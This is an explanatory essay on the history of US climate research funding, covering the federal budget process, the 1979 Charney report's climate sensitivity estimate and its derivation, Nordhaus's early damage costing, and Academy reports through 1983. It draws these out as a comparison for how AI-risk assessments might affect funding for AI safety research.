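# Scientific assessment reports and the founding budget of US global change research, with the question they raise for AI risk

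## How is a US research budget made, and what could be measured about warming before 1990?

The US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP) coordinates federal agencies' work on changes in the Earth's climate, oceans, land and living systems. It had 13 member agencies and departments at the time of the National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017). By the USGCRP's own account, it began as a presidential initiative in 1989, and Congress wrote it into law in November 1990 with the Global Change Research Act. The government spent $3.7 billion on it between fiscal years 1989 and 1993, according to *Preparing for an Uncertain Climate* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then analysed technical questions for Congress. A fiscal year (FY) starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so FY1990 began in October 1989.

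The common account of how US global change research got its money is that scientists assessed the evidence and warned the government, which then funded the research. This account credits assessment reports, in which an appointed panel states what scientists know about a question and how certain they are. People usually have in mind the 1979 report of a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney, later studies by the National Research Council, and the 1990 first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Experts have recently begun to publish statements and assessments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone who hopes these will bring public money to AI safety research (research on preventing serious harm from such systems) has reason to ask whether the climate reports did so for climate research.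 Answering that requires knowing how money gets into a federal research budget and what anyone could measure about warming at the time.

### One research dollar, from agency to law

Research money is discretionary, which means Congress must approve it every year. Less than 40% of federal spending was discretionary when the Congressional Research Service (2008) described the process. Suppose the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and ocean agency, wants a dollar for research on how carbon moves between the air, the sea and the land.

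Planning starts about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. In the spring, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, usually sends every agency instructions and deadlines, and the agencies submit their requests in September, about 13 months before the year begins, according to the Congressional Research Service. NOAA's managers have to fit carbon research into a total that also pays for forecasts, satellites and fisheries work. According to the National Science Foundation (NSF) guide *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process*, agencies work within OMB's guidance on funding levels and priorities, and OMB makes the final decisions about what they may propose. Much of this control dates from the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921. Riccard (2024), in *The Executive Budget Process*, describes the resulting President's request as both a statement of priorities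 and a unified plan for federal money.

On that calendar, agencies would have started preparing the FY1990 request in about the spring of 1988, and it went to Congress in January 1989.

The request is not binding. It starts the debate in Congress, where each agency defends its own part before the appropriations subcommittees, the groups of members who write the spending bills, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The House and the Senate now have 12 such subcommittees each, and each subcommittee is responsible for one bill. The two chambers pass their versions, settle the differences and send the bill to the President. The bills he signs become the enacted budget, which can differ a good deal from the request. If the bills are not signed by 1 October, Congress passes a stopgap called a continuing resolution.

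The USGCRP's plan for FY2002 shows its money spread across seven of these bills. NOAA's money for carbon research was in the bill for the Departments of Commerce, Justice and State and the federal courts, inside a large account called Operations, Research, and Facilities. Only the committee's accompanying report had a line for climate and global change. At the Department of Agriculture, money for soil carbon research came from the agriculture bill, while money for forest carbon research came from the interior bill, which funds the Forest Service.

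### A subject without an advocate

Seven agencies shared the subject when the program began: NOAA, NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Departments of Energy, Agriculture and the Interior, and the Environmental Protection Agency. Climate was not the main job of any of them. NOAA forecasts storms, for example, while Energy is concerned with fuel supplies and Agriculture with crops. When an agency must cut, its managers have good reason to protect the work Congress created it to do. A congressional subcommittee making cuts weighs NOAA's climate research against federal courts and embassies, and it cannot move money from NASA's climate satellites if a different bill funds them. No one in this process is responsible for judging whether the country spends enough on climate research as a whole.

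In 1966, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that climate research had "no single natural advocate in the Federal structure" and no clear mechanism for budget decisions, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), a history of federal support for climate science. In the mid-1960s, all meteorological research together got roughly $50 million a year, and climate change got a few percent of that. Congress tried to fix these problems with the National Climate Program Act of 1978, which set up a coordinating office at NOAA but let each agency submit its own budget independently. The National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) cites an earlier Council review that found this arrangement was one reason there was no integrated program.

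Growing interest in global change did not by itself produce an advocate either. In the 1980s NASA, NOAA and the National Science Foundation each started programs in the field and then fought one another for the lead, according to *This far and no further*, a history of the interagency committee that had to resolve the dispute.

The budget crosscut, a single table of several agencies' spending on one subject, changed this. The ordinary budget sorts money by agency and, according to the House Budget Committee's *Budget Process*, by 20 broad functions. Global change fits neither system, but a crosscut gives it a row and a total of its own. The USGCRP's table for FY2001, for instance, has a row showing $214.2 million for the global carbon cycle from seven agencies, including $160.6 million from NASA and $5.8 million from NOAA. With such a table, OMB can look at the whole subject at once, notice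 gaps and duplicate projects, and defend or cut a single total. Scientists outside government can also ask for a single amount. The 1990 Act made the practice mandatory. Under the U.S. Code, an interagency committee gives the agencies yearly guidance on their budget requests, and each agency must attach a report that identifies its global change work.

The crosscut works largely on the executive side, though, and Congress still divides the program up. The Office of Technology Assessment complained in 1993 that the program was "splintered into several parts" in Congress and that no one there considered it as a whole at any stage of authorising, funding or overseeing it. The USGCRP itself warned that its budget totals were estimates and that actual spending would depend partly on decisions inside the agencies. The totals also depend on how projects are classified. The program counts "focused"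 work and lists separately the "contributing" or related work that agencies began for other reasons, so a total can rise without any extra spending when agencies reclassify a contributing project as focused.

Three advisory bodies appear repeatedly in this history, and none of them distributes the program's money. The National Academy of Sciences ("the Academy") is a private society of elected scientists that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government. No agency has to follow its advice, so its influence depends mainly on its prestige.

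The Academy did most of that advising through the National Research Council (NRC), which appointed expert committees and published their reports. The 1990 Act also made the NRC responsible for evaluating the program's science and recommending priorities.

Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, in 1976. According to the USGCRP, OSTP advises the President on policy and budgets where science matters. In 1987, OSTP's director set up the Committee on Earth Sciences, the interagency group that designed the program.

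### Four claims that are easy to run together

"Scientists knew about global warming" can mean at least four things: that carbon dioxide in the air is rising, that warming will follow, that the warming is already detectable, or that someone has worked out what it will cost. In both 1979 and 1990, some of these were much better established than others.

The rise in carbon dioxide was measured directly. Charles David Keeling began tracking the gas in the late 1950s, at first on temporary money from an international research year, and the concentration rose every year. By 1979 the rise was no longer in dispute. By 1990 the record was good enough for researchers in other fields to use as ordinary data. In *To Slow or Not to Slow*, the economist William Nordhaus (1991) fitted concentrations against emissions from 1850 to 1986 and estimated, with a small margin of error, that about half of what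 people emit ends up in the atmosphere.

Scientists calculated that warming would follow, using the physics of how gases absorb heat and computer models of the atmosphere. In 1979 Charney's panel estimated climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global mean temperature if carbon dioxide doubles, at 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 1991 Nordhaus still used 3°C, the middle of that range. The models had improved by then, but they were hard to check because the oceans take up heat slowly, which makes temperature lag behind the rise in gases. Nordhaus cited estimates of this lag from 6 to 95 years and assumed an average of 50. With a lag that long, a correct forecast could go unconfirmed by temperature measurements for decades.

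Detecting warming means showing that the observed change is larger than natural variation would produce, so a run of warm years is not enough. Nobody had done this by 1979, when some scientists doubted that the world was warming at all and others attributed any warming to a natural cycle, according to the American Institute of Physics. By 1990 scientists disagreed about whether warming had been detected. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, had told reporters in 1988 that "the evidence is pretty strong that the greenhouse effect is here", but most of his colleagues would not go that far, and neither did the IPCC in 1990. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment still described it as generally accepted that unequivocal detection needed another decade of measurements.

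The cost of the damage from warming was the least understood. In 1979 government advisers warned of smaller harvests and flooded coasts but did not put a price on them. As late as 1991, Nordhaus wrote that calls for strong action had come "without any serious attempt to weigh the costs and benefits".

### How Nordhaus put a price on warming

His own estimate was among the first, and it shows what "costed" could mean at the time. He used a table to set out, by sector, what a doubling of greenhouse gases and 3°C of warming would do to the American economy.

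He began by sorting US national income for 1981, about $2.4 trillion, by how much each line of business depends on the weather. The most exposed group was farming, forestry and fishing, at about 3% of the total. Another 10% or so, including construction, energy, water transport, hotels and coastal land, was moderately exposed. He judged the remaining 87%, including factories, banks and government offices, almost unaffected. He then put dollar figures on the exposed sectors where he could, mostly by converting studies that the Environmental Protection Agency had summarised in 1988 into national-accounts terms.

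| Sector | Effect of doubled greenhouse gases, billions of 1981 dollars |
|---|---|
| Farms | −10.6 to +9.7 |
| Electricity demand (more cooling) | −1.65 |
| Other space heating (less needed) | +1.16 |
| Land lost to the sea | −1.55 |
| Protecting sheltered coasts | −0.90 |
| Protecting open coasts | −2.84 |
| Central estimate, all sectors | −6.23 |

That central figure is 0.26% of national income, which people remember as a "quarter of one percent." For construction, water transport, forestry and tourism, Nordhaus could give only the direction of the effect, as a plus or minus sign.

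The table's entries add up to exactly −$6.23 billion with farming at the midpoint of its range, a loss of $0.45 billion. Rising seas then account for $5.29 billion, or 85% of the damage. Farming's share is small only because a large possible loss and a large possible gain cancel out. Crop studies disagreed about whether warming would help or hurt farms, so the total ranges from a loss of about 0.7% of income at the bad end of the farm range to a gain of about 0.2% at the good end.

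Nordhaus called the subject "terra incognita" and said his estimate left out human health, the variety of species and the pleasures of everyday life. To allow for these, he raised the figure to about 1% of world income, an adjustment he called purely ad hoc. His hunch was that the true number was unlikely to exceed 2%. He also warned that small, poor countries might suffer severely. The reduction in greenhouse gases that his model recommended depended on these adjustments. It was very small with only the damage he had identified, 11% with the ad hoc 1%, and about a third with 2% and future losses weighed more heavily.

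Later economists faulted many of these choices, but no choice of method could have removed a more basic limitation. Each number estimates what a future climate would do to an economy structured like that of 1981, and none records a loss that anyone had suffered. Losses from warming could not yet be measured, because no one could attribute a ruined harvest to warming before showing that the warming stood out from natural variation. The drought of 1988 did plenty of visible harm, and much of the public blamed the greenhouse effect for it, but no one had demonstrated the link.

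Nordhaus's paper appeared in July 1991, eight months after Congress passed the Global Change Research Act. By the time the Act passed, the agencies had spent the first year's money. So OMB, the President and Congress agreed to pay for a large research program on a danger when the only estimate of its cost was a sector-by-sector guess based on no observed damage, and they were not persuaded by a record of losses.

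## What did the Charney report establish, and how?

The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), the 22-page report of Charney's panel, is the document people most often credit with putting global warming before the US government. Its main result is a climate sensitivity of about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The panel reached it partly through textbook physics, and partly by judging five computer runs, most of them unpublished, which was much less secure than the physics.

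### Who asked for it, and why

Frank Press, a geophysicist, was President Carter's science adviser and director of OSTP. He asked the Academy for an independent judgement on the existing studies of carbon dioxide and climate, and on how certain their results were. The Academy gave the job to the NRC's Climate Research Board, chaired by the meteorologist Verner Suomi.

Historians usually trace the request to a study of carbon dioxide by JASON, a group of mostly academic physicists who advise the US government, largely on defence. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald led the study, which JASON began in the summer of 1978 for the Department of Energy. The following April, in *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate*, MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues (1979) calculated that atmospheric carbon dioxide would double by about 2035 if fossil-fuel use kept growing at 4.3% a year.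 The simple climate model they built gave an average warming of 2.4°C for that doubling, with 0.7°C at the equator and 10 to 12°C at the poles.

They also wrote about harm, opening with the Soviet wheat failure of 1972 and the drought in the Sahel to show how much trouble a small shift in climate can cause. They thought the West Antarctic ice sheet could lose a third to a half of its volume within a century once it began to break up, and that melting all of it would raise sea level by 5 metres. They called the problem "sufficiently serious to justify a comprehensive research effort" and ended with a critique of an existing research plan.

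The JASON study probably prompted Press's request, though the Charney report doesn't confirm this. Press had an obvious reason to want a second opinion, because the JASON members were new to the field and admitted it, thanking advisers whose knowledge "far exceeds that of the contributors to this report". The Academy's panel also met three months after the study came out. Neither the panel's preface nor Suomi's foreword names the study as the reason for the request, and Suomi mentioned only "a number of investigations" that agreed in predicting a warmer Earth.

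### Nine scientists and one question

Charney and eight colleagues met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July 1979, and some of them kept consulting one another for several weeks afterwards. Charney, Akio Arakawa and Cecil Leith were atmospheric modellers, Robert Dickinson and Richard Goody were atmospheric physicists, and Henry Stommel, Carl Wunsch and James Baker were oceanographers. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist, worked on the carbon cycle and later became the IPCC's first chairman. Suomi wrote that the board had looked outside its own membership for "unbiased viewpoints", although Leith sat on both the board and the panel.

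The board also had government liaison members, including three congressional committee aides and people from all seven agencies that would share the global change program ten years later. Their membership does not prove that anyone read the report or acted on it, but it makes ignorance inside the agencies a poor explanation for the decade that passed before the large program began.

The Academy gave the panel a fairly broad written charge: to identify the premises behind current understanding, assess how uncertain they were, and summarise the subject for policymakers. The board and the panel narrowed it. Suomi explained that they had started with one question, which was how well scientists could project changes in the climate if carbon dioxide were certain to rise on a known schedule.

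The Charney report did not cover how much fuel people would burn, which the panel did not consider itself competent to forecast, or what a changed climate would do to human society. It also made no new study of how forests and soils take up carbon, which an international scientific committee had just reviewed.

The panel borrowed enough findings about carbon to show that the question was worth asking. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had risen from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to about 334 in 1979. It would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use grew at 4% a year, and 15 to 20 years later at 2%. If fuel use stayed at the 1979 level, the concentration would not double until well into the twenty-second century.

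The panel estimated that the surface would warm 2 to 3.5°C if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled, whenever that might happen. Popular summaries tend to leave out the doubling. Climate Files, an online archive, describes the study as concluding that the surface will warm by that much "at the present rate of carbon emissions".

### Working the feedback formula

In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues first calculate the extra heating from added carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the infrared radiation that the Earth's surface gives off. If the amount in the air doubles and nothing else changes, the lower atmosphere, land and oceans together gain about 4 watts per square metre. For scale, the Earth absorbs roughly 240 watts per square metre of sunlight.

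The panel considered this heating estimate accurate to within 25%, because researchers had tested the methods behind it against laboratory measurements and, indirectly, against satellite readings. It warned that crude estimates could be badly wrong, citing the JASON study, which had put the heating at 6 to 8 watts.

The next step turns heating into temperature. A warmer planet gives off more heat, so it warms until the extra heat leaving for space matches the extra heat coming in. The panel wrote this as

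ΔT = ΔQ / λ

where ΔT is the eventual warming, ΔQ is the extra heating of 4 watts per square metre, and λ (lambda) is the number of extra watts per square metre that the Earth sheds for each degree it warms. A large λ means that the planet gets rid of heat easily and warms little.

Suppose first that only the temperature changes and the warming sets off no further changes, which are called feedbacks. Then λ is 4σT³, where σ is a known constant and T is the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, about 255 kelvin (−18°C). This comes to about 4, so the warming is 4 ÷ 4, or about 1°C.

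Warmer air holds more water vapour, which absorbs infrared radiation more strongly than carbon dioxide does. The panel assumed that relative humidity would stay the same as the air warmed, which model studies broadly supported. The added vapour cuts λ to about 2, and the warming becomes 4 ÷ 2, or 2°C. Warming also melts snow and ice, exposing darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. The panel thought this probably took another 0.3 off λ, leaving 1.7, which makes the warming 4 ÷ 1.7, or about 2.4°C.

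The panel put the uncertainty in λ at 0.8 either way. With λ at 2.5 the formula gives 1.6°C, and with λ at 0.9 it gives about 4.4°C, which the panel reported as 4.5. Because λ is the divisor, an error of the same size in λ changes the top of the range much more than the bottom. Taking 0.3 off λ adds less than 0.1°C when λ is 4, but about 0.35°C when λ is 2. When feedbacks are already strong, any further feedback has a larger effect, and this is a large part of why scientists have found high sensitivities so hard to rule out.

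The range also assumes heating of exactly 4 watts. Including the panel's 25% uncertainty about that figure would widen the range to about 1.2 to 5.6°C, though reaching either extreme would require both errors to push the warming estimate in the same direction.

If MacDonald and colleagues used their 6 to 8 watts to get 2.4°C, their λ must have been between 2.5 and 3.3, which implies much weaker feedbacks than Charney's panel found. The two studies' agreement on 2.4°C would then be partly a coincidence, and weak evidence that either was right.

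### Clouds

Clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat from the surface. On balance, low clouds cool the Earth, and high, thin clouds probably warm it. So more low cloud in a warmer world would reduce the warming, and more high cloud would add to it.

In the panel's example, a 1% increase in cloud at every level would reduce absorbed sunlight by about 0.9 watts per square metre and heat loss by about 0.5, a net cooling of 0.4. The extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide would drop from 4.0 to 3.6 watts, and with λ at 1.7 the warming would drop from about 2.4 to 2.1°C. At that rate, 10% more cloud at every level would cancel the extra heating. The report originally printed 0.3 instead of 0.9, which would have meant the added cloud warmed the planet, and the Academy issued an erratum.

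No one knew how cloud cover would change, and the panel called clouds "one of the weakest links" in the models. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes hundreds of kilometres wide. A single cloud is far smaller than a box, so modellers used rough rules to estimate the cloud in each one. They could adjust the rules until the model reproduced today's clouds, but the panel pointed out that this does not guarantee the model's clouds will respond correctly to more carbon dioxide. No observations were detailed enough to check the modelled clouds.

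### Five runs from two laboratories

The panel used general circulation models, which calculate winds, heat and moisture over a three-dimensional grid, for its main estimate. It had results from two teams that had built their models independently. Syukuro Manabe led one at NOAA's laboratory in Princeton, and James Hansen led the other at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York. The American Institute of Physics describes the NOAA models as arguably the most important climate models anyone built. Both laboratories were federal, so the 1979 assessment depended on research that the government had already been paying for.

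| Run | Land and sea | Ocean | Seasons | Clouds can change | Warming for doubled CO2 | Status in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | Simplified sector | No heat storage | No | No | About 3°C | Published |
| Manabe 2 | Simplified sector | No heat storage | No | Yes | About 3°C | Manuscript |
| Manabe 3 | Realistic globe | Surface layer only | Yes | No | About 2°C | Personal communication |
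| Hansen 1 | Realistic globe | Surface layer only | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C | In a research proposal |
| Hansen 2 | Realistic globe | No heat storage | No | Yes | 3.9°C | Personal communication |

The panel set aside a British model because it held sea surface temperature fixed, which largely determines the result in advance. In every run the panel used, the poles warmed most, with peak warming of 4 to 8°C.

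Charney and colleagues asked which way each model was likely to be wrong, rather than averaging the five numbers. One difference between the models was how they moved moist air upward. Manabe's method allowed it to rise only where the air was already saturated and unstable, so too little vapour reached the upper atmosphere. Hansen's method let it rise through drier layers without mixing in any of the dry air, so the vapour went too high. When Hansen's group tried Manabe's method in a version of its own model, appreciably less vapour and cloud reached high levels. The snow and ice also extended too far towards the equator in Hansen's first run, which exaggerated the effect of melting. In Manabe's first two runs, their edge was too close to the pole.

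The panel concluded that Hansen's results were probably too high and Manabe's too low, and used them as bounds. The lower bound was 2°C. For the upper bound, the panel used the 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's two runs instead of the 3.9°C from the other.

Charney's group then widened the model bounds, which it called "at best informed guesses". It had found no evidence that low clouds or anything else would appreciably reduce the warming, so it lowered the bottom bound by only 0.5°C. It was more concerned about high clouds, so it raised the top bound by 1°C. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most probable value.

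The evidence for both ends of this much-quoted range was weaker than its reputation suggests. The 3.5°C came from a research funding proposal, and the 2°C came from a model run that had not yet been published. In that run, Manabe's team had quadrupled carbon dioxide and kept clouds fixed. The panel then halved the resulting warming, while noting that the effect of melting ice might not scale in proportion. The panel's criticism of the snow line applied to Manabe's first two runs but not to this one, so part of the argument for treating 2°C as an underestimate did not apply to the run that produced it.

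The panel also did not say how likely the true value was to fall inside the range. Its summary gives 3°C with a "probable error" of 1.5°C, which in statistics means even odds that the true value is within 1.5°C of the estimate. The body of the report says more confidently that the warming "will be" in the range.

The report had a better basis for its confidence that warming would come at all. Anyone could follow the simple calculation on paper, the complex models roughly agreed with it, and no model run gave negligible warming. The members wrote that they "tried but have been unable" to find an effect that would make the warming negligible, and conceded that they could never be sure they had not missed one. The outside scientists they thanked for comments included Richard Lindzen, who later became the best-known scientific advocate of a low climate sensitivity.

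### Why the ocean made waiting risky

All of these numbers describe the final temperature. How long the temperature takes to get there depends mostly on the ocean, and the panel disagreed with the usual assumption about how the ocean takes up heat. Modellers generally assumed that heat spread quickly through a surface layer about 70 metres deep and passed only very slowly into the water beneath, so the air would come close to its final temperature in a decade or so.

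The panel thought this overlooked the water just below the surface layer. Across more than half of the ocean's area, winds push surface water together and force it downward, carrying heat into a much larger reservoir. The panel estimated that the water sinks 10 to 20 centimetres a day, or roughly 35 to 75 metres a year. With this reservoir included, the ocean's capacity to absorb heat over a few decades is nearly ten times that of the surface layer alone.

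Warming a 70-metre column of seawater by one degree takes about 290 million joules per square metre. Dividing this by a λ of 1.7 gives a rough estimate of five years for the surface to close most of the gap to its final temperature. With ten times the heat capacity, it would take about fifty years. The panel itself spoke of a delay of a few decades.

The sinking water would also carry carbon down, and the panel thought this might partly explain why less carbon dioxide was building up in the air than estimates of human emissions implied. This gave the panel some support, independent of temperature records, for the delay.

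Because of the delay, the warming measured in any year is well below the warming that year's carbon dioxide will eventually cause. The panel wrote that people might get no warning until enough carbon dioxide had accumulated to make an appreciable change in climate inevitable. The lack of clear warming in 1979 was therefore only weak evidence against the theory.

Suomi, the chairman of the parent board, drew the practical conclusion in his foreword: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The warning was his, though people often quote it as a finding of the Charney panel. He also wrote that the conclusions might be "comforting to scientists but disturbing to policymakers".

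The argument is a good reason not to wait for detection before acting, but it does not establish which action to take. Someone who accepted it could have favoured cutting fuel use, building sea walls or paying for research.

### No damage, no policy, no budget

The report contains no estimate of damage. The panel judged that the models were not "at all reliable" for predicting regional climate. Two models could produce similar averages for a latitude band but very different monsoons. Farmers and coastal cities depend on those regional details, and the panel wrote that regional changes might well be significant but that no one could yet project them adequately.

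The Charney report recommends no limits on fuel use and proposes no research program. It points to gaps in knowledge. Cloud observations were too sparse to check the models, the water below the ocean's surface layer needed "careful consideration" as a store of carbon, and regional forecasts would improve with better understanding and faster computers. But the report does not rank these gaps, assign them to agencies or estimate what filling them would cost, so it contained nothing that an OMB examiner could have entered in a budget table.

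The JASON study came closer than the Charney report to making a case for funding, because it described possible harm, called for research and reviewed an actual plan. The Charney report had greater scientific authority but asked for less.

Early readers seem to have connected the Charney report with energy more than with research. Under a headline about a report to the "president's adviser," Barbat (1979) wrote in *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2* that the carbon dioxide issue had moved a step closer to US energy policy in November 1979.

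### How the range has fared

*Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (World Economic Forum, 2019) described the Charney report as the first comprehensive assessment of climate change due to carbon dioxide. Suomi had more accurately called it a "preliminary report covering but one aspect of this many-faceted issue". He also noted that it mostly confirmed earlier studies. The report added a careful judgement of how far to trust those studies, made by people with no model of their own among the five runs.

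That judgement lasted. The National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983) reprinted excerpts from the report instead of starting again. A retrospective about thirty years later, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: Perspectives on a Scientific Assessment*, found that many of its conclusions were still valid. The IPCC gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 1990, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. By then it was also giving the range a probability of at least two in three, whereas Charney's panel had given no probability.

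The IPCC's latest full assessment, in 2021, finally narrowed the range to a likely 2.5–4°C and a very likely 2–5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. It relied less on climate models than earlier assessments and combined the warming measured since the nineteenth century, evidence from ancient climates and a better understanding of clouds. It concluded that changes in clouds on balance add to the warming, though clouds are still the largest source of uncertainty. The assessment estimated the heating from doubled carbon dioxide at 3.9 watts per square metre, compared with the Charney panel's 4.

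The projection of fuel use that the panel borrowed was less accurate. Emissions grew much more slowly than 4% a year after 1979. By 2025 the carbon dioxide concentration was about 425 parts per million, roughly 50% above its preindustrial level, so it will not have doubled by 2030. The panel was right to treat the timing of a doubling separately from its estimate of the warming a doubling would cause.

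The upper end is still in dispute. In 2025 James Hansen and colleagues argued for a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, which is well above the IPCC's likely range and equal to the top of Charney's 1979 range, which Hansen's own model run had helped to set. They think air pollution, which reflects sunlight, has hidden more warming than the IPCC assumes. Also in 2025, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared climate models with satellite measurements of how fast the Earth is gaining heat, and found that models with a low sensitivity could not reproduce the increase in that rate since 2001. This counts against the bottom of Charney's range but does not show that Hansen's higher estimate is right.

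## Why did the Academy reports of 1966 to 1985 bring no large program?

The Charney report was one of at least six Academy studies of human influence on the climate between 1966 and 1983, and most of them asked for more research. If expert agreement were enough to bring in research money, the money should have come in these years.

### The requests of 1966 and 1975

The 1966 Panel on Weather and Climate Modification found that climate research had no natural advocate in the government. In those years "modification" mostly meant seeding clouds to make rain. According to Spencer Weart's history of the subject for the American Institute of Physics, the panel saw no cause for dire warnings but wanted the government to watch the rise in carbon dioxide closely. Its members wrote that "the atmosphere is not a dump of unlimited capacity" and admitted that nobody knew what the capacity was. Their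 main conclusion was that the government should spend more on research.

The reports were badly timed. Federal spending on meteorological research grew sixfold after inflation between 1958 and 1967, then barely kept ahead of prices for the next two decades. Weather modification, such as rainmaking, did better than most of the field, and by the early 1970s the National Science Foundation was spending almost as much on it as on all the other atmospheric sciences combined.

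In the early 1970s droughts caused famines abroad and hurt American farmers, and newspapers began to cover climate. In 1975 an Academy committee that managed the American part of an international atmospheric research program published a much more specific request. It asked for a national climate research program, with federal spending doubled from less than $20 million in 1974 and doubled again by 1980, to just under $80 million a year.

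The committee put a price on its proposed program but did not agree on the danger that justified it. Its members insisted that the climate could deteriorate rapidly but could not agree on how likely this was. They warned of "either a natural or man-made climatic catastrophe" when some scientists were worried about a sudden return to an ice age and others, probably the majority, about warming. Because the committee had not agreed on the danger, the 1975 report is a poor test of what consensus can achieve, but it does show that including a cost figure was not enough to bring a large program.

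Congress did pay for one very large atmospheric study in this period. Supersonic airliners were a current political issue, and Congress funded three years of work by more than a thousand scientists on how a fleet of them would affect the upper atmosphere. The study addressed a specific question about one product. It produced a lot of data that climate researchers later used, but it did not become a permanent program.

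### "Energy and Climate" and the 1978 Act

Two years later the Academy connected climate to energy, which the government already cared about. In the National Academies' *Energy and Climate* (1977), a panel led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle examined what would happen if the world kept increasing its use of fossil fuel. The panel projected an eventual warming of more than 6°C, which would shift crop belts and severely affect food supplies in countries where farming was already marginal. It expected the threat to force people to curb the growth of fuel use long before the warming got that far.

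The foreword to the National Academies study warned against both panic and complacency and called for "a lively sense of urgency" about research. In the *Overview and Recommendations*, the panel said that if further work substantiated the danger, it might be necessary to reverse the trend in fossil fuel consumption. Any such decision was far off, but the *New York Times* put the study on its front page with a headline about coal.

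The link to energy gave climate research a possible patron in the new Department of Energy. But it also drew the attention of the oil, coal and electricity industries, just as President Carter was proposing to move the country from oil to coal.

The National Climate Program Act of 1978 grew out of the earlier worry about food. White House staff drafted it in 1974, mainly to increase funding for research and monitoring. In May 1976 a congressional committee held the first hearings devoted primarily to climate change. Before the bill passed, members of both parties reshaped it to provide climate information of immediate economic value to states and localities. The Carter administration resisted these changes but then gave way.

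The office that the Act created at NOAA had a weak mandate and a budget of a few million dollars. The state climatologists, whose services had been the main interest of members of Congress, never got the federal support they had asked for. Members introduced six climate bills in 1977, six in 1978, none in 1979, and no more than one a year after that until the late 1980s. Passing the Act seems to have used up most of the political interest.

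### The Energy Department's bid

Another request for money, this one specifically for carbon dioxide research, came in 1977 from officials at the Department of Energy rather than from an Academy panel. They proposed to take charge of research on greenhouse gases, from monitoring carbon dioxide to predicting the economic effects of warming. The department was spending $1.5 million a year on the subject and asked for as much as $30 million. One administrator said the government needed the data in less than a decade to decide whether to promote coal and the synthetic fuels made from it.

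This bid had a proposed budget, an agency that wanted to do the work, and a decision that the results would inform. The Academy's newly created Climate Research Board opposed it, calling the plan poorly designed and overambitious. Other agencies disliked it too, partly because it would have given Energy a subject they considered theirs. The board may well have been right, but the scientists with the most authority on the question had argued against a twentyfold increase in Energy's money for studying it.

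The department did win large increases, though some of the growth was money moved from other programs. Reviews of its program also continued. *The Carbon Dioxide Problem* (Abarbanel, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1980) assessed the program for JASON, the group whose 1979 study preceded the Charney report. MacDonald and William Nierenberg, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, helped write the 1980 assessment.

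In July 1979, the month Charney's panel met, Carter proposed an $88 billion plan for synthetic fuels. The carbon dioxide program, at $30 million a year, would have cost about one three-thousandth of that each year. Frank Press, who had requested the Charney report, was not inclined to let the science impede Carter's energy policy. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel 2010) quotes a letter he wrote about a draft warning from another White House office in April 1980, months after he received the Charney panel's findings. He called it a "serious disservice to the public" to raise widespread concern over hazards "so speculative and uncertain".

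Funding for climate research stopped growing in 1980, under President Carter, because Congress was trying to balance the budget. Ronald Reagan, who took office in 1981, planned to cut carbon dioxide research in particular, which his officials considered unnecessary. James Hansen's group at NASA was among those that lost funding. After the *New York Times* reported on its front page his finding that the world had been getting warmer, the Department of Energy withdrew money it had promised him, and he had to lay off five people. A staff scientist at the department said the question was "whether we have jobs rather than how we spend money."

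Representative Albert Gore and a few colleagues held hearings to embarrass the administration. In 1982 a House Science and Technology Committee session covered both research offering "some of the first measurable evidence" of an effect from carbon dioxide and the President's 1983 request for the Energy program, including changes in its scope and direction. The hearings mattered mainly because they drew some press coverage. An aide close to the process told Weart's sources that the popular media were the most effective way to convince a member of Congress that a scientific issue was important. The administration backed away from the worst of the cuts, but it had already ended some important projects abruptly.

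Scientific findings did protect some money here, through newspapers and a handful of sympathetic members, but they only reduced the loss.

That same year, the Academy's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: A Second Assessment* (1982) reviewed and updated Charney's work and kept his panel's range for climate sensitivity. The meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky led the new panel. Of these reports, this one fits the common account worst, because two panels in three years had given the same answer while the program that paid for much of the research was at risk of being shut down.

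### "Changing Climate"

Congress had meanwhile ordered a broader study. The Energy Security Act of June 1980 set up a corporation to produce synthetic fuels. To satisfy members worried about carbon dioxide, the act also required the Academy to study the gas's effects, including economic and social ones. The Academy gave the job to a Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee under William Nierenberg.

An earlier panel under the economist Thomas Schelling had suggested the likely answer in a letter in the spring of 1980. Its members wrote that carbon dioxide would pose very hard and divisive questions, most of which they could not answer yet, but they added, "we believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

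The government was slow to pay even for the assessment. The White House science office provided $250,000 at the start and approved the rest only in June 1981, after Nierenberg and his staff lobbied the office and Congress. The delay set the committee back almost a year. The National Research Council eventually did the work under an Energy Department contract. The nearly 500-page report, *Changing Climate*, came out in October 1983.

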